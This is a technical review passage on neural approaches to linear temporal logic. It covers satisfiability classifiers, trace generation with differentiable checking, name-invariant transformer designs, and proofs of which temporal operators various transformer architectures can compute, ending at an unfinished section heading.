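All the formulas in LTLPattern126 and LTLRandom35 are satisfiable, so these models never learned to recognise unsatisfiable ones. Engineers also need to detect such formulas, because checking a system against contradictory requirements wastes effort. Several later networks therefore classify any formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

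Kreber trained such a network on 1.4 million formulas from the harder dataset. Longer formulas were more often unsatisfiable, so Kreber balanced satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at every size to prevent the network from guessing satisfiability from length. In a further check that largely ignored the temporal parts of each formula, only a minority of the unsatisfiable formulas were already contradictory at their first step. Recognizing most of the others as unsatisfiable probably required some reasoning about time.

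The network uses only the encoder half of a transformer and averages its outputs over all positions to get a single probability. With eight separate layers, its error rate on new formulas from the same generator was 1.56%. A variant that applies one layer 20 times in a row reached 0.35%, although it has far fewer parameters. The number of repetitions has to match the number used in training. A network trained with 12 repetitions had an error rate of 1.1% when run with 12 and 22.1% when run with 6.

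For finite traces, *Teaching LTLf Satisfiability Checking to Neural Networks* presents LTLfNet, a network whose structure follows the formula. It computes a list of numbers for each subformula from the lists of its parts, using a separate learned function for each operator. For "and", it averages the two lists, so their order makes no difference. For U, it joins the lists end to end, because order matters. For example, (west U door) ∧ G ¬door is unsatisfiable, but swapping *west* and *door* inside the U makes it satisfiable.

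LTLfNet reached 99.25% accuracy on random formulas, compared with 83.95% for a transformer. All the networks were trained on only 16,000 formulas. Built-in structure is a big advantage with so little data, and the transformer's low score may be due more to the small training set than to its architecture.

LTLfNet's results on formulas from other sources are much weaker than they look. It scored 100% on two industrial collections, but these contain only satisfiable formulas, so a program that always answered "satisfiable" would do equally well. On a third collection, made from common patterns, its accuracy was 54.18% and its F1 score was 70.28%. (The F1 score combines the share of "satisfiable" answers that are right with the share of satisfiable formulas that the network finds.) A program that always answered "satisfiable" would get exactly these scores if 54.18% of the formulas were satisfiable.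 The scores on the fourth collection, 89.77% and 94.61%, fit the same explanation. LTLfNet apparently recognised almost no unsatisfiable formulas unlike those it was trained on. It took 327 seconds on the fourth collection, compared with almost 76,000 for an exact solver, but always answering "satisfiable" would take even less time.

### Learning from a trace checker

A network that only says whether a formula is satisfiable gives the user no evidence to check. *SAT-verifiable LTL Satisfiability Checking via Graph Representation Learning* (2023) identified this weakness in earlier work and trained a network to generate a satisfying trace along with each "satisfiable" answer. In 2024, Luo and colleagues built a trace checker out of neural network operations, which lets the check guide the training.

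An ordinary checker can't do this, since its answer is only true or false. Training works by small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves a false result false, which gives no hint of the right direction. The remedy is to make the checker differentiable, so that its result changes gradually with its inputs. A simple version replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, "and" with the minimum, "or" with the maximum and "not" with 1 minus the value. The value of a U b at step i then follows from the values at that step and the next:

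value(a U b, i) = max( b at i, min( a at i, value(a U b, i + 1) ) )

Suppose a network proposes a two-step trace whose second step repeats forever. Proposition a has the values 0.9 at step 0 and 0.6 at step 1, and b has the values 0.1 and 0.8. The value of a U b is 0.8 at step 1 and max(0.1, min(0.9, 0.8)) = 0.8 at step 0. A small increase in b at step 1 raises the value at step 0, while small changes to the other three numbers don't affect it, so training pushes b at step 1 towards 1. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 gives an ordinary trace, which an exact checker can evaluate.

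Luo and colleagues call their network VSCNet. Their code release, *Learning to SAT-verifiably Check LTL Satisfiability via Differentiable Trace Checking* (2024), gives the counts for the network's best version on 20,000 test formulas.

| | Answer "satisfiable" | Answer "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 satisfiable formulas | 9,939 | 61 |
| 10,000 unsatisfiable formulas | 146 | 9,854 |

The network answered correctly 98.96% of the time and produced a valid trace for 9,298 of the 10,000 satisfiable formulas. It took about 174 seconds to process the whole test set, and checking the traces took another 17 seconds.

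### Which answers a user can trust

The network called 146 unsatisfiable formulas in this table satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula has no valid trace, so a trace check catches every one of these errors. The check depends only on the formula and the trace, not on how the trace was produced. If users accept "satisfiable" only with a valid trace, they will never accept it wrongly, but at least 641 correct answers also lack a valid trace and will remain unconfirmed.

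No such check exists for the 61 satisfiable formulas that the network labeled unsatisfiable. A formula is unsatisfiable only if no possible trace satisfies it, and nothing in the network's output distinguishes the 61 wrong answers from the 9,854 right ones. Failing to find a trace doesn't prove that none exists. An exact solver can prove it by searching a finite set of states that covers every possibility. The method in *SAT-based Explicit LTL Reasoning*, for example, builds these states as it searches for a lasso. It can stop at the first lasso that satisfies the formula, but it has to rule out every lasso before answering "unsatisfiable".

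An error rate of 61 in 10,000 is small, but it was measured on a test in which half the formulas were unsatisfiable, which is rare elsewhere. Of 50 million random formulas generated for LTLfNet, only about 0.4 million, or 0.8%, were unsatisfiable. If VSCNet kept the same error rates on a set with that proportion, about 43% of its "unsatisfiable" answers would be wrong. An engineer who relied on them would often search for a contradiction that does not exist.

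An unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying trace, so evidence of unsatisfiability must take another form. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the solver BLACK returns an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of the requirements that still contradict one another. A core makes the conflict easier to understand, but a solver still has to confirm that it is contradictory. Kreber mentions formal proofs in temporal resolution as another form of evidence but does not pursue them. A network can also produce a certificate for a solver to verify, and *Neural Model Checking* applies this approach to hardware.

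### Combining a network with a solver

Hahn and colleagues propose generating many traces with the transformer, checking each one, and running a classical solver if none is valid. A bad network can make this combination slower, but it remains as reliable as the solver, because every "satisfiable" answer comes with a checked trace and every "unsatisfiable" answer comes from the solver.

Whether the network saves time depends on the formulas. Suppose the network needs t seconds and succeeds with probability p, and the solver needs T seconds. If the check takes almost no time and the network's failures are unrelated to the solver's running time, trying the network first takes t + (1 − p)T seconds on average. This is less than T if T is greater than t/p. With the figures for LTLUnsolved254, 15 seconds and 83%, the network is worth trying if the solver would need more than about 18 seconds. The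 network can never succeed on an unsatisfiable formula, so trying it first always adds time. Running both at once avoids the delay but takes more computing power.

The order can also be reversed, so that the network quickly discards unpromising formulas and a solver checks the rest. *Teaching LTLf Satisfiability Checking to Neural Networks* suggests this for tasks with many candidate formulas, such as finding conflicts between a system's goals. The solver's check ensures that the accepted candidates are correct, but it can't recover good ones that the network wrongly discarded.

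A third option is to keep the classical algorithm and use the network only to guide its search. Kreber notes that this preserves full correctness for problems of any size, including unsatisfiable formulas.

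## How nesting and variable names affect neural networks

An LTL formula is a tree in which each operator has one or two arguments that may contain further operators, but a transformer reads it as a sequence of symbols. Proposition names are also arbitrary, so a ∧ X b and c ∧ X d pose the same problem. A standard transformer has to learn both facts from examples, and what it learns may fail on longer formulas or unfamiliar names. Researchers have therefore changed how transformers represent positions and names.

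### Positions in a tree

Attention by itself ignores order, so it would treat `Uab` and `Uba` as the same three symbols, although a U b and b U a mean different things. A transformer therefore takes the list of numbers that represents each symbol and adds a second list, called a positional encoding, that depends on the symbol's position. The standard encoding counts this position from the left.

Shiv and Quirk (2019), in *Novel positional encodings to enable tree-based transformers*, replaced this count with the path from the top of the tree to the symbol. They developed the method for translating computer programs, which are also trees. In LTL every step down leads to an operator's first or second argument, so a pair of digits can record it: 10 for the first argument and 01 for the second. The rules are:

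- The operator at the top of the tree gets only zeros.
- To go down to an argument, put its pair at the front and drop the last pair.
- To go back up, delete the front pair and add 00 at the end.

For the formula (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b), or `&UabUa!b` in Polish notation, three pairs are enough.

| Symbol | Place in the line | Path from the top | Tree encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∧ | 1 | none | 00 00 00 |
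| U | 2 | first | 10 00 00 |
| a | 3 | first, first | 10 10 00 |
| b | 4 | first, second | 01 10 00 |
| U | 5 | second | 01 00 00 |
| a | 6 | second, first | 10 01 00 |
| ¬ | 7 | second, second | 01 01 00 |
| b | 8 | second, second, first | 10 01 01 |

With this encoding, the same relation in the tree always corresponds to the same calculation. Replacing the front pair in the encoding of an operator's second argument with 10 gives the encoding of its first argument. This takes the b in the fourth row to the a above it, and the ¬ in the seventh row to the a above that. The calculation is a linear map (multiplication by a fixed matrix), which a transformer's attention layers can learn. In the line, by contrast, the distance between two arguments depends on the size of the first one. The second argument of ∧ starts at place 5 here, but it would start at place 25 if the first argument had 23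 symbols.

Longer formulas also contain positions that never occurred in training, such as positions 36 to 50 for a model trained on formulas of up to 35 symbols. But a longer formula need not be much deeper, since a tree with 63 symbols can fit within five steps of its root. Most of the paths from the root to a symbol would then have occurred in training, or at least combine steps that did.

The test results fit this explanation. Tree positions helped Hahn and colleagues' models on both longer propositional formulas and longer LTL formulas. On propositional formulas of size 35 to 50, semantic accuracy was 86.1% with tree positions and 75.7% with standard positions. On formulas no longer than those in training, the two encodings worked equally well. Shiv and Quirk found a similar pattern in program translation. Their network scored up to about 20 percentage points higher than an earlier network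 designed for trees on the hardest datasets, but it tended to do slightly worse on short programs.

The encoding has a fixed length, which Shiv and Quirk set to hold 32 steps. For deeper symbols, it drops the steps nearest the top of the tree, so two symbols in different halves of a formula can get the same encoding. Nearby positions can also be hard to tell apart, so the full method multiplies the second pair by a number p, the third by p² and so on, which gives the most recent steps more weight. It joins several copies of the encoding, each with its own p learned during training.

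### Measuring sensitivity to names

Two pairs of formula and trace are equivalent up to renaming, or alpha-equivalent, if a one-to-one renaming of propositions in both the formula and the trace turns one pair into the other. Operators and constants stay the same. For example, swapping a and b turns the formula a ∧ X b with the trace a ; b ; {true} into b ∧ X a with the trace b ; a ; {true}. With n names available, a formula with k distinct propositions has n!/(n − k)! versions, which is 120 when n and k are both 5 and 3,628,800 when both are 10.

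A standard transformer represents each variable name with its own learned list of numbers, called an embedding. Nothing forces the embeddings of a and b to play the same role, and a name outside the training vocabulary has no embedding. Training may not solve this, since *Renamer* (Ankner, Renda and Carbin, 2023) found that ordinary transformers remained sensitive to variable names even when trained on computer code tasks in which renaming variables makes no difference.

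Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, introduced a score for this sensitivity, called alpha-covariance. The tester gives the model m renamed versions of one formula, changes the names in each answer back to the original ones, and counts the number d of different answers that remain. The score is

alpha-covariance = 1 − (d − 1) / (m − 1)

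It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ.

With three names, a, b and c, the formula a ∨ b has six versions. A hypothetical model always makes the alphabetically first proposition true at step 0.

| Version | Model's answer | Answer in the original names |
|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b | a ; {true} | a ; {true} |
| a ∨ c | a ; {true} | a ; {true} |
| b ∨ a | a ; {true} | b ; {true} |
| b ∨ c | b ; {true} | a ; {true} |
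| c ∨ a | a ; {true} | b ; {true} |
| c ∨ b | b ; {true} | b ; {true} |

Two different answers remain, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, although all six answers are correct. A model that always chose the proposition on the left would score 1, and so would one that always gave the incorrect answer {true}. Alpha-covariance therefore measures consistency and has to be read together with semantic accuracy. It also ignores how often each answer occurs, so one odd answer out of six lowers the score as much as an even split.

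### Random embeddings

The 2025 method splits each embedding into two parts. All propositions share the same learned first part, which marks them as propositions. The second part is a random vector that differs for each proposition. Operators and constants have their own learned first parts, and their second parts are all zeros.

The program draws new random lists of numbers for the propositions' embeddings at every training step. The same list may stand for a at one step and for d at the next, so the model cannot learn a fixed meaning for it and can use it only to tell propositions apart. To add a name after training, the program draws another random list. In one variant, every number in the list is 1 or −1, so five numbers are enough for 2⁵ = 32 names. The model also uses the embeddings to produce output. At each output step, it compares the direction of its final list of numbers with that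 of every symbol's embedding and gives the closest symbols the highest probabilities.

The two parts need to be similar in size. When Işık and colleagues stopped scaling them separately, accuracy on their LTL test with up to ten propositions fell from 90.76% to 29.53%. Because the method uses random draws, it may also produce different traces for the same formula.

### One stream for each proposition

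In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li removed the random draw. Their symbol-invariant transformer makes one copy of the formula, called a stream, for each proposition. In the stream for a, the mark "this" replaces every a and the mark "other" replaces every other proposition. The formula a ∧ X b gives two streams:

| Stream | Contents |
|---|---|
| a | this ∧ X other |
| b | other ∧ X this |

Only the two marks have embeddings, so the names themselves never enter the network. Every stream passes through the same layers with the same weights, and adding a name only requires adding another stream.

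Separate streams lose some information, since both b U c and c U b become "other U other" in the stream for a. The network therefore also builds a combined view by averaging the lists of numbers from all the streams at each position, except that at a proposition it uses the list from that proposition's own stream. The streams can then use this view through attention.

The decoder, which writes the trace, has the same set of streams, and each one reads the encoder's stream for the same proposition. When Işık and Li replaced this link with a link to the combined view, accuracy on their larger LTL test fell from 90.47% to 20.93%. To choose the next symbol, the network averages the streams' scores for operators, constants and punctuation, and takes each proposition's score from its own stream.

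This design makes the answer independent of the names. Swapping a and b in a ∧ X b gives b ∧ X a. The two streams exchange contents, so the stream for b now contains "this ∧ X other", which was previously in the stream for a. The shared weights perform the same calculation on each stream, and an average does not depend on the order of its numbers, so the output is the same trace with a and b swapped. Işık and Li prove this for every renaming, so alpha-covariance is always 1, apart from possible rounding errors, even if the trace is wrong.

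*Renamer* earlier built a similar guarantee into networks for code, but without support for new names. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) does so for puzzles such as Sudoku, where swapping digits in the puzzle swaps them in the solution.

### Training with names in a fixed order

To test how much a model relies on names, Işık and colleagues renamed the propositions in the LTLRandom35 training data so that they always first appeared in the trace in the same order. If that order starts with a, a model can learn to write a before any other proposition, whatever the formula. The test formulas kept their random names, so relying on this pattern would hurt the model's test performance.

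Işık and Li repeated the test with their model. They also trained models on 80,000 formulas instead of the usual 800,000. "Random renaming" in the table is a simpler remedy, a standard transformer trained with the variable names shuffled at every step.

| Training data | Model | Semantic accuracy | Alpha-covariance, five propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard | 98.23% | 91.80% |
| Fixed order | Standard | 34.13% | 40.91% |
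| Fixed order | Random renaming | 97.96% | 98.86% |
| Fixed order | Random embeddings | 95.94% | 98.29% |
| Fixed order | Symbol-invariant | 98.24% | 100% |
| One tenth | Standard | 87.47% | 85.64% |
| One tenth | Random renaming | 89.50% | 97.82% |
| One tenth | Random embeddings | 87.32% | 94.34% |
| One tenth | Symbol-invariant | 93.46% | 100% |

The standard model's sharp drop in accuracy shows that it can depend heavily on variable names, but the training data were designed to cause this. With names assigned at random, the same model was right 98.23% of the time. Random renaming also restored nearly all the lost accuracy without any change to the network. In this experiment, the symbol-invariant design added only 0.28 percentage points of accuracy, though it also guarantees consistency. With little training data, it beat random renaming by about four points. This makes sense because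 a network that treats all names alike doesn't need examples of the same formula with different names.

### More propositions and longer formulas

A second experiment tested whether the models could handle more propositions than in training. It used formulas with up to ten propositions and 50 symbols, instead of five and 35, with at most 100 formulas for each combination of the two counts. For comparison, one standard model was trained on formulas with up to ten propositions.

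On propositional formulas, the symbol-invariant model reached 95.05% and clearly beat every other model, including the one trained with ten propositions. On LTL formulas it reached 90.47%, but the other models did about as well. Işık and Li conclude that the main difficulty in the LTL test was reasoning about time rather than keeping track of propositions.

They also tried removing the combined view, which stopped the streams from exchanging information. Accuracy fell from 95.05% to 72.35% on propositional formulas but only from 90.47% to 84.13% on LTL formulas. This supports their conclusion, since the network uses the combined view to relate one proposition to another. But the propositional formulas also included "exactly one of" and "if and only if", which the LTL formulas lacked. These operators tie the values of two propositions closely together, so accuracy on an LTL test with requirements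 such as G(a ↔ X b), where ↔ means "if and only if", might depend much more on how the network handles names.

The 2025 study had found a considerable advantage for random embeddings over random renaming on the LTL grid. Part of that advantage probably came from the training data rather than from how the models handled names. Işık and Li noticed that the training set contained only one formula with no propositions and relatively few with one, and that the random-renaming model failed on almost all test formulas with no propositions. They added more of these simple formulas and retrained all the LTL models, and the gap in those cases closed.

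Despite high accuracy on the grid, the models often changed their answers when propositions were renamed. In the 2025 study, the model with random embeddings had an alpha-covariance of 28.34% on LTL formulas with ten propositions, measured on 120 renamings of each, or about 86 different answers per formula. The model trained with ten propositions scored about the same, at 28.42%. Many of these answers may be correct, but which one a model gave depended on the names.

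### The comparison with GPT-5.2

Işık and Li, who first posted their paper in January 2026, also tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. They set its reasoning effort to medium and gave it four solved examples. To limit the cost, they used 3,000 formulas from each standard test set instead of about 100,000, and ten formulas per grid combination instead of 100.

| Test | Symbol-invariant model | GPT-5.2 |
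|---|---|---|
| LTL, standard test | 98.24% | 86.83% |
| LTL, grid | 90.47% | 81.45% |
| Propositional logic, standard test | 98.03% | 99.73% |
| Propositional logic, grid | 95.05% | 99.49% |

GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on propositional formulas with up to ten names, so the number of names is unlikely to explain its lower scores in LTL. Reasoning about time is a likely cause, but the test set-up may also have contributed. Only the propositional test forced answers into a fixed format, which prevents formatting errors. The LTL prompt also allowed logical operators in symbolic traces without specifying that the formula must hold for every assignment of values to the propositions a trace leaves open. A model that treated one satisfying assignment as enough would lose marks for misunderstanding the task.

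The comparison also favours the small network because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of formulas from the same generator. This makes the comparison a fair test of which system to use for such formulas, but not of which one reasons better in general. Speed also matters for that choice, and GPT-5.2 took 37 seconds per LTL formula on average, while the small network needed about 5 milliseconds for a propositional formula with ten names.

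GPT-5.2 had an alpha-covariance of 77.56% on LTL formulas with five propositions, but Işık and Li measured this with the model's reasoning turned off. The score is therefore weak evidence of how consistent the model would be with the settings that produced 86.83%.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with a later model, so these figures describe GPT-5.2, not the current abilities of language models. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) evaluates newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it tests them on writing proofs about specifications in TLA+, a language that includes temporal logic, rather than on finding a satisfying trace.

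### Costs and limits

The symbol-invariant network repeats a standard transformer's computation for every proposition, so its attention computation grows as S × L² for S propositions and a sequence of length L. This is manageable with ten propositions. Going from five to ten on the LTL grid raised memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes for a batch of 64 formulas. Programs and mathematical proofs can contain hundreds of variables, and the method becomes impractical at that scale. Dropping some of the per-proposition streams would reduce the computation, but the choice of which to drop must not depend on the propositions' names, or the network is no longer guaranteed to be invariant to renaming.

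An existing model can be converted without starting its training over. Işık and Li converted a trained standard transformer by using its embedding of a for "this" and its embedding of b for "other", and copying the remaining weights. After one more pass through the training data, the converted model reached 85.91% on the LTL grid, slightly more than the 84.13% of a network with the same design trained from scratch. Neither had the combined view, which would have added new weights.

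Treating variable names as interchangeable is right only when the names carry no meaning. Işık and colleagues give the example of variables for an electricity bill and a water bill, which may play the same role in a program but mean different things to a reader. Renaming *request* and *grant* consistently in a formula and its traces does not change whether the traces satisfy the formula, but anyone translating an English requirement into LTL needs to know which variable stands for the request and which for the grant.

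The guarantee is also limited to renaming. G a ∧ F b and F b ∧ G a have the same satisfying traces, but tree positions distinguish the first argument of "and" from the second, so the network can still give different outputs for them.

The symbol-invariant transformer cannot output a name that is absent from its input, because it creates its streams from the propositions in the input. This doesn't matter in trace generation, where a satisfying trace never needs a proposition that the formula lacks, but it rules out tasks such as writing a proof that introduces a new variable. Işık and Li suggest keeping spare streams for new names but have not tested this.

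## Which temporal operators transformers can compute

Besides giving transformers LTL problems to solve, researchers use LTL to study what transformers can compute. A transformer that reads a string and answers yes or no accepts a certain set of strings, called a language. An LTL formula also defines a language, the set of strings that satisfy it. If a type of transformer can recognise exactly the languages that certain temporal operators can define, those operators describe what it can compute on strings of any length.

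The formulas in this research mostly use the past operators P, Y and S, because a language model processes each symbol using only the symbols to its left. As defined here, all three operators exclude the current position.

### Star-free languages and Kamp's theorem

A regular expression builds a language from single letters by combining two languages with "or", putting strings from one language after strings from another, or repeating a language zero or more times, written with a star. For example, (ab)* contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on, and (ab)+ is the same language without the empty string. A language is star-free if some expression describes it without repetition, with complement ("every string except these") allowed instead.

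The language (ab)+ is star-free, although the usual way of writing it uses repetition. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, describe (ab)* as every string except those that begin with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. Leaving out the empty string as well gives (ab)+. An LTL formula can do the same. Evaluated just after the last letter, it is

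Y b ∧ ¬P(a ∧ Y a) ∧ ¬P(b ∧ ¬Y a)

This means that the last letter is b, no a comes directly after another a, and every b has an a directly before it.

Parity, the set of strings with an even number of b's, is regular but not star-free. It is regular because a two-state automaton can recognise it by switching state at every b. For each star-free language there is a number n such that, once a block occurs n times in a row, adding one more copy never changes whether the string belongs to the language. Parity has no such n, because adding one more b always changes whether the string belongs.

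McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that the star-free languages are exactly those that first-order logic can define using the order of positions. By Kamp's theorem, LTL can define the same languages. Gabbay and colleagues showed in 1980 that S (since) is the only temporal operator needed to define them if the formula is evaluated at the end of the string.

### Hard attention gives all of LTL

Yang and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers with hard attention, strict masking and no positional encoding recognise exactly the star-free languages. Hard attention takes information only from the highest-scoring position and settles ties by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost one, whereas the soft attention in ordinary transformers mixes information from many positions according to their weights. Strict masking prevents a position from attending to itself. The result still holds when positions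 attend only to earlier ones and ties go to the nearest.

The proof uses B-RASP, a small programming language whose only data are lists of truth values, with one value for each position. A program starts with a list for each letter that shows where the letter occurs. Each further line makes a new list in one of two ways. It can combine existing lists at each position with "and", "or" and "not". It can also look up, from each position, the nearest earlier position that meets some condition and copy a truth value from there, or use a default if there is no such position. (B-RASP also allows lookups to the right.)

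One lookup is enough to compute φ S ψ. The program finds the nearest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false and copies the value of ψ from it, or returns false if there is no such position. If ψ is true there, φ has been true at every position since. If ψ is false there, φ is false too, so no ψ further back can make φ S ψ true. For b S a, the program finds the nearest earlier letter other than b and checks whether it is an a. In the string abbcb, b S a is true at the third letter, where the lookup finds the initial a, and false at the fifth, where it finds the c.

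A transformer can run such a program because attention can do the lookups and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can do the rest. Conversely, B-RASP can imitate the transformer because the network's internal values come from a finite set. The alphabet is finite, and hard attention combines a position's value with the value from at most one other position, so if m values are possible before an attention step, at most m² + m are possible after it. A fixed number of truth values per position can therefore encode everything the network computes.

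A B-RASP program can also check brackets nested up to two deep, as in (())(()()). It marks every opening bracket directly followed by a closing bracket, along with that closing bracket. It then checks that the unmarked brackets, which are ()() in this example, also form matching pairs.

Small changes to the transformer change which languages it can recognise. If positions can also attend to themselves, as in most transformers in use, a hard-attention network can no longer distinguish b from bb at the start of a string. It then recognises only star-free languages in which doubling a letter never matters, which excludes (ab)+. Adding a positional encoding of sine waves with rational frequencies lets the network recognise the language of even-length strings, which is not star-free, but still not parity.

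### Soft attention gives only P

Soft attention turns out to be weaker under similar conditions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, made the following assumptions:

- Every number in the network comes from a fixed finite set, and the network rounds all results to it, including those inside attention.
- Attention weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1 before rounding.
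- Each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.
- There is no positional encoding.
- The network gives its answer at an end marker placed after the last letter.

They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the languages defined by formulas whose only temporal operator is P. They proved the same for hard attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score. The extra power in the 2023 theorem therefore comes from the rule for breaking ties. Without a positional encoding, two earlier positions with identical contents get the same score, and only a rule that picks the nearest one can separate them.

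With P alone, a formula can require that the first letter be b, as in P(b ∧ ¬P true), or that a b come somewhere after an a, as in P(b ∧ P a). It cannot require that the last letter be b or that a b come directly after an a, nor can it define (ab)+. A language is in this fragment exactly when its smallest deterministic automaton never returns to a state it has left. The language (ab)+ fails this test because its automaton alternates between two states as it reads abab.

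The task is also harder because the network answers at the end marker, where it has to find the last letter among all the earlier ones. Checking for a b would be trivial if the network answered at the last letter, because every position has access to its own letter.

P alone is enough to describe everything such a network does because the network rounds its attention weights. When attention is spread over too many positions, each weight rounds to 0, so only a limited number of positions can have non-zero weights. Computing the sums inside attention therefore only requires counting up to a fixed limit, which nested P operators can do. For example, P(ψ ∧ P ψ) means that ψ was true at two or more earlier positions.

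### Repairing attention that vanishes

The other half of the proof has to show that a transformer can compute P ψ on strings of any length. Giving equal weight to every earlier position where ψ is true works only if there are not too many such positions. The result is then 1 if there is at least one and 0 if there are none. If there are too many, their weights all round to 0, and the result is 0 when it should be 1.

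The attention span is the largest number of positions that can share attention before this happens. Li and Cotterell illustrate their solution with a span of one position and a formula ψ that is true at positions 1, 3 and 5.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First attention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ and first attention | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
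| Second attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First or second attention | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first attention step is correct at positions 1 to 3. At positions 4 and 5 there are two earlier positions with ψ, so each would get a weight of 1/2, which rounds to 0. The third row marks the positions where ψ is true and the first attention step found an earlier ψ, which is only position 3. The second layer attends only to marked positions, so at positions 4 and 5 its single weight does not round to 0 and it gives the correct answer. Combining the two attention results with "or" gives the correct value of P ψ at every position.

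The same construction works for a span of N positions. The marks then fall on the second through (N + 1)th positions where ψ is true, so there are at most N marks and the second layer's weights don't vanish. The first layer fails only after more than N positions where ψ is true, and by then at least one marked position lies to the left.

### Training to length 40 and testing to length 500

Li and Cotterell then tested whether trained transformers have the same limits. They trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on 512 strings of each length from 41 to 500. For each language, they did 15 runs, one for each combination of five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted a success if any run reached 100% accuracy. For comparison, they also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and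 updates an internal memory.

| Language | Definable with P alone | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, best run | LSTM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter is b | Yes | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Contains an a and, later, a b | Yes | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Last letter is b | No | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
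| Contains ab as neighbours | No | 62.1% | 57.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets one deep, (ab)* | No | 87.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Brackets up to two deep | No | 83.4% | 64.2% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Parity | No | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | No | 83.3% | 53.6% | 100% | 86.9% |

Three more languages fit the same pattern. The transformers reached 100% on all five languages that P can define and on none of the seven that it cannot. They did little better than guessing on parity. Not every LSTM run succeeded, but those that did show that the training data contained enough information.

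Transformers may also fail to learn a language that they can represent. They averaged only 88.8% on "contains an a", which the formula P a expresses.

The equivalence with P also holds for transformers that predict the next symbol, as language models do. On one language outside the fragment, the best such model predicted only 98.3% of the symbols acceptably. Strict masking also mattered on strings that begin with bb, where the best transformer reached 100% with it but 95.8% when positions could attend to themselves.

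### Local attention adds Y

Some transformers restrict attention to a window of recent positions, usually to save computation. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) proved that adding such local attention can also increase the range of languages a transformer can recognise. An attention head that attends only to the previous position can compute Y. Transformers that combine such heads with heads that attend to the whole past recognise exactly the languages definable with P and Y. These include (ab)+, whose formula above uses only these two operators, and the language of strings in which some a is immediately followed by b, which is defined by P(b ∧ Y a).

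Local heads cannot replace global ones. With local heads alone, the network's output depends only on a fixed number of final letters, so it can't check the first letter of a long string. Without a suitable positional encoding, a wider window is weaker than a window of one. A head with a window of four can detect an a among the last four letters but not which of them it was, so the network can't recognise "the last letter is a". However, a network whose heads have a window of one may need up to four layers to compute what one head with a window of four can.

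Formulas whose only temporal operators are P and Y still can't recognize brackets nested up to two deep. In a long run of ()(), the last few symbols look the same whether or not an outer bracket is still open. A formula can use Y to look back only a fixed number of steps, and it can't use P to determine which earlier event was most recent.

The experiments used the same training and test lengths as in 2025. Transformers with both global and one-position heads had perfect runs up to length 500 on all six test languages definable with P and Y. Those with only global heads reached at most 97.2% on (ab)*.

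The results for two-deep brackets are harder to interpret. The best run with only global heads scored 99.8% and made no errors up to length 320, although in theory such models cannot recognize this language. With rotary positional encoding, a common method that represents relative distance, models with only four-position windows scored 100% up to length 500 in every run. These models have five layers, so their answers can depend on at most the last 20 letters. No fixed number of final letters determines whether a string of brackets is balanced. The endings of the test strings must therefore have been enough to determine the answers, which makes this test much easier than recognizing the language.

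Li and Cotterell also trained models the size of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. Replacing half the heads with one-position heads lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the positional encoding. They advise caution because the models and the dataset were small.

### Counting with C-RASP

C-RASP is a related programming language that can count. In C-RASP, #φ is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, at which φ is true. A program can add and subtract these counts and compare the results. This is enough to recognise balanced brackets of any depth. The program checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal at the end, and that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way. The string `())(` passes the first check but fails the second at its third symbol. To limit the depth to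 four, the program also checks that #( − #) ≤ 4 at every position.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as soft-attention transformers that round all their numbers except the sums inside attention. These transformers use masking but no positional encoding, and a start marker comes before the string. Each level of nested counting in C-RASP corresponds to one transformer layer.

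They also proved that each extra layer lets transformers recognise more languages. Let Lₖ contain the strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so that aabbba is in L₃. A transformer with k layers can recognise Lₖ, but one with k − 1 layers cannot. The proof reduces the program to a single level of counting, which can compare totals but is largely insensitive to order. It fixes the beginning and end of the string so that the innermost comparisons have constant results throughout the middle, removes those comparisons, and repeats the process until one level is left. That level cannot distinguish between the remaining strings.

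In the experiment, the model had to predict at each position which symbols could come next. This task is slightly easier because the model receives only strings that belong to the language, so k layers are enough for Lₖ₊₂. The training strings had 201 to 250 letters and the test strings up to 400, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. Accuracy on L₄ was 22% with one layer and 100% with two, and accuracy on L₆ was 37% with three layers and 100% with four, as the theory predicted. The results fit the theory less well for the hardest languages. Ten layers should be enough for L₁₂, but the trained model reached only 62%.

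### How long the training strings must be

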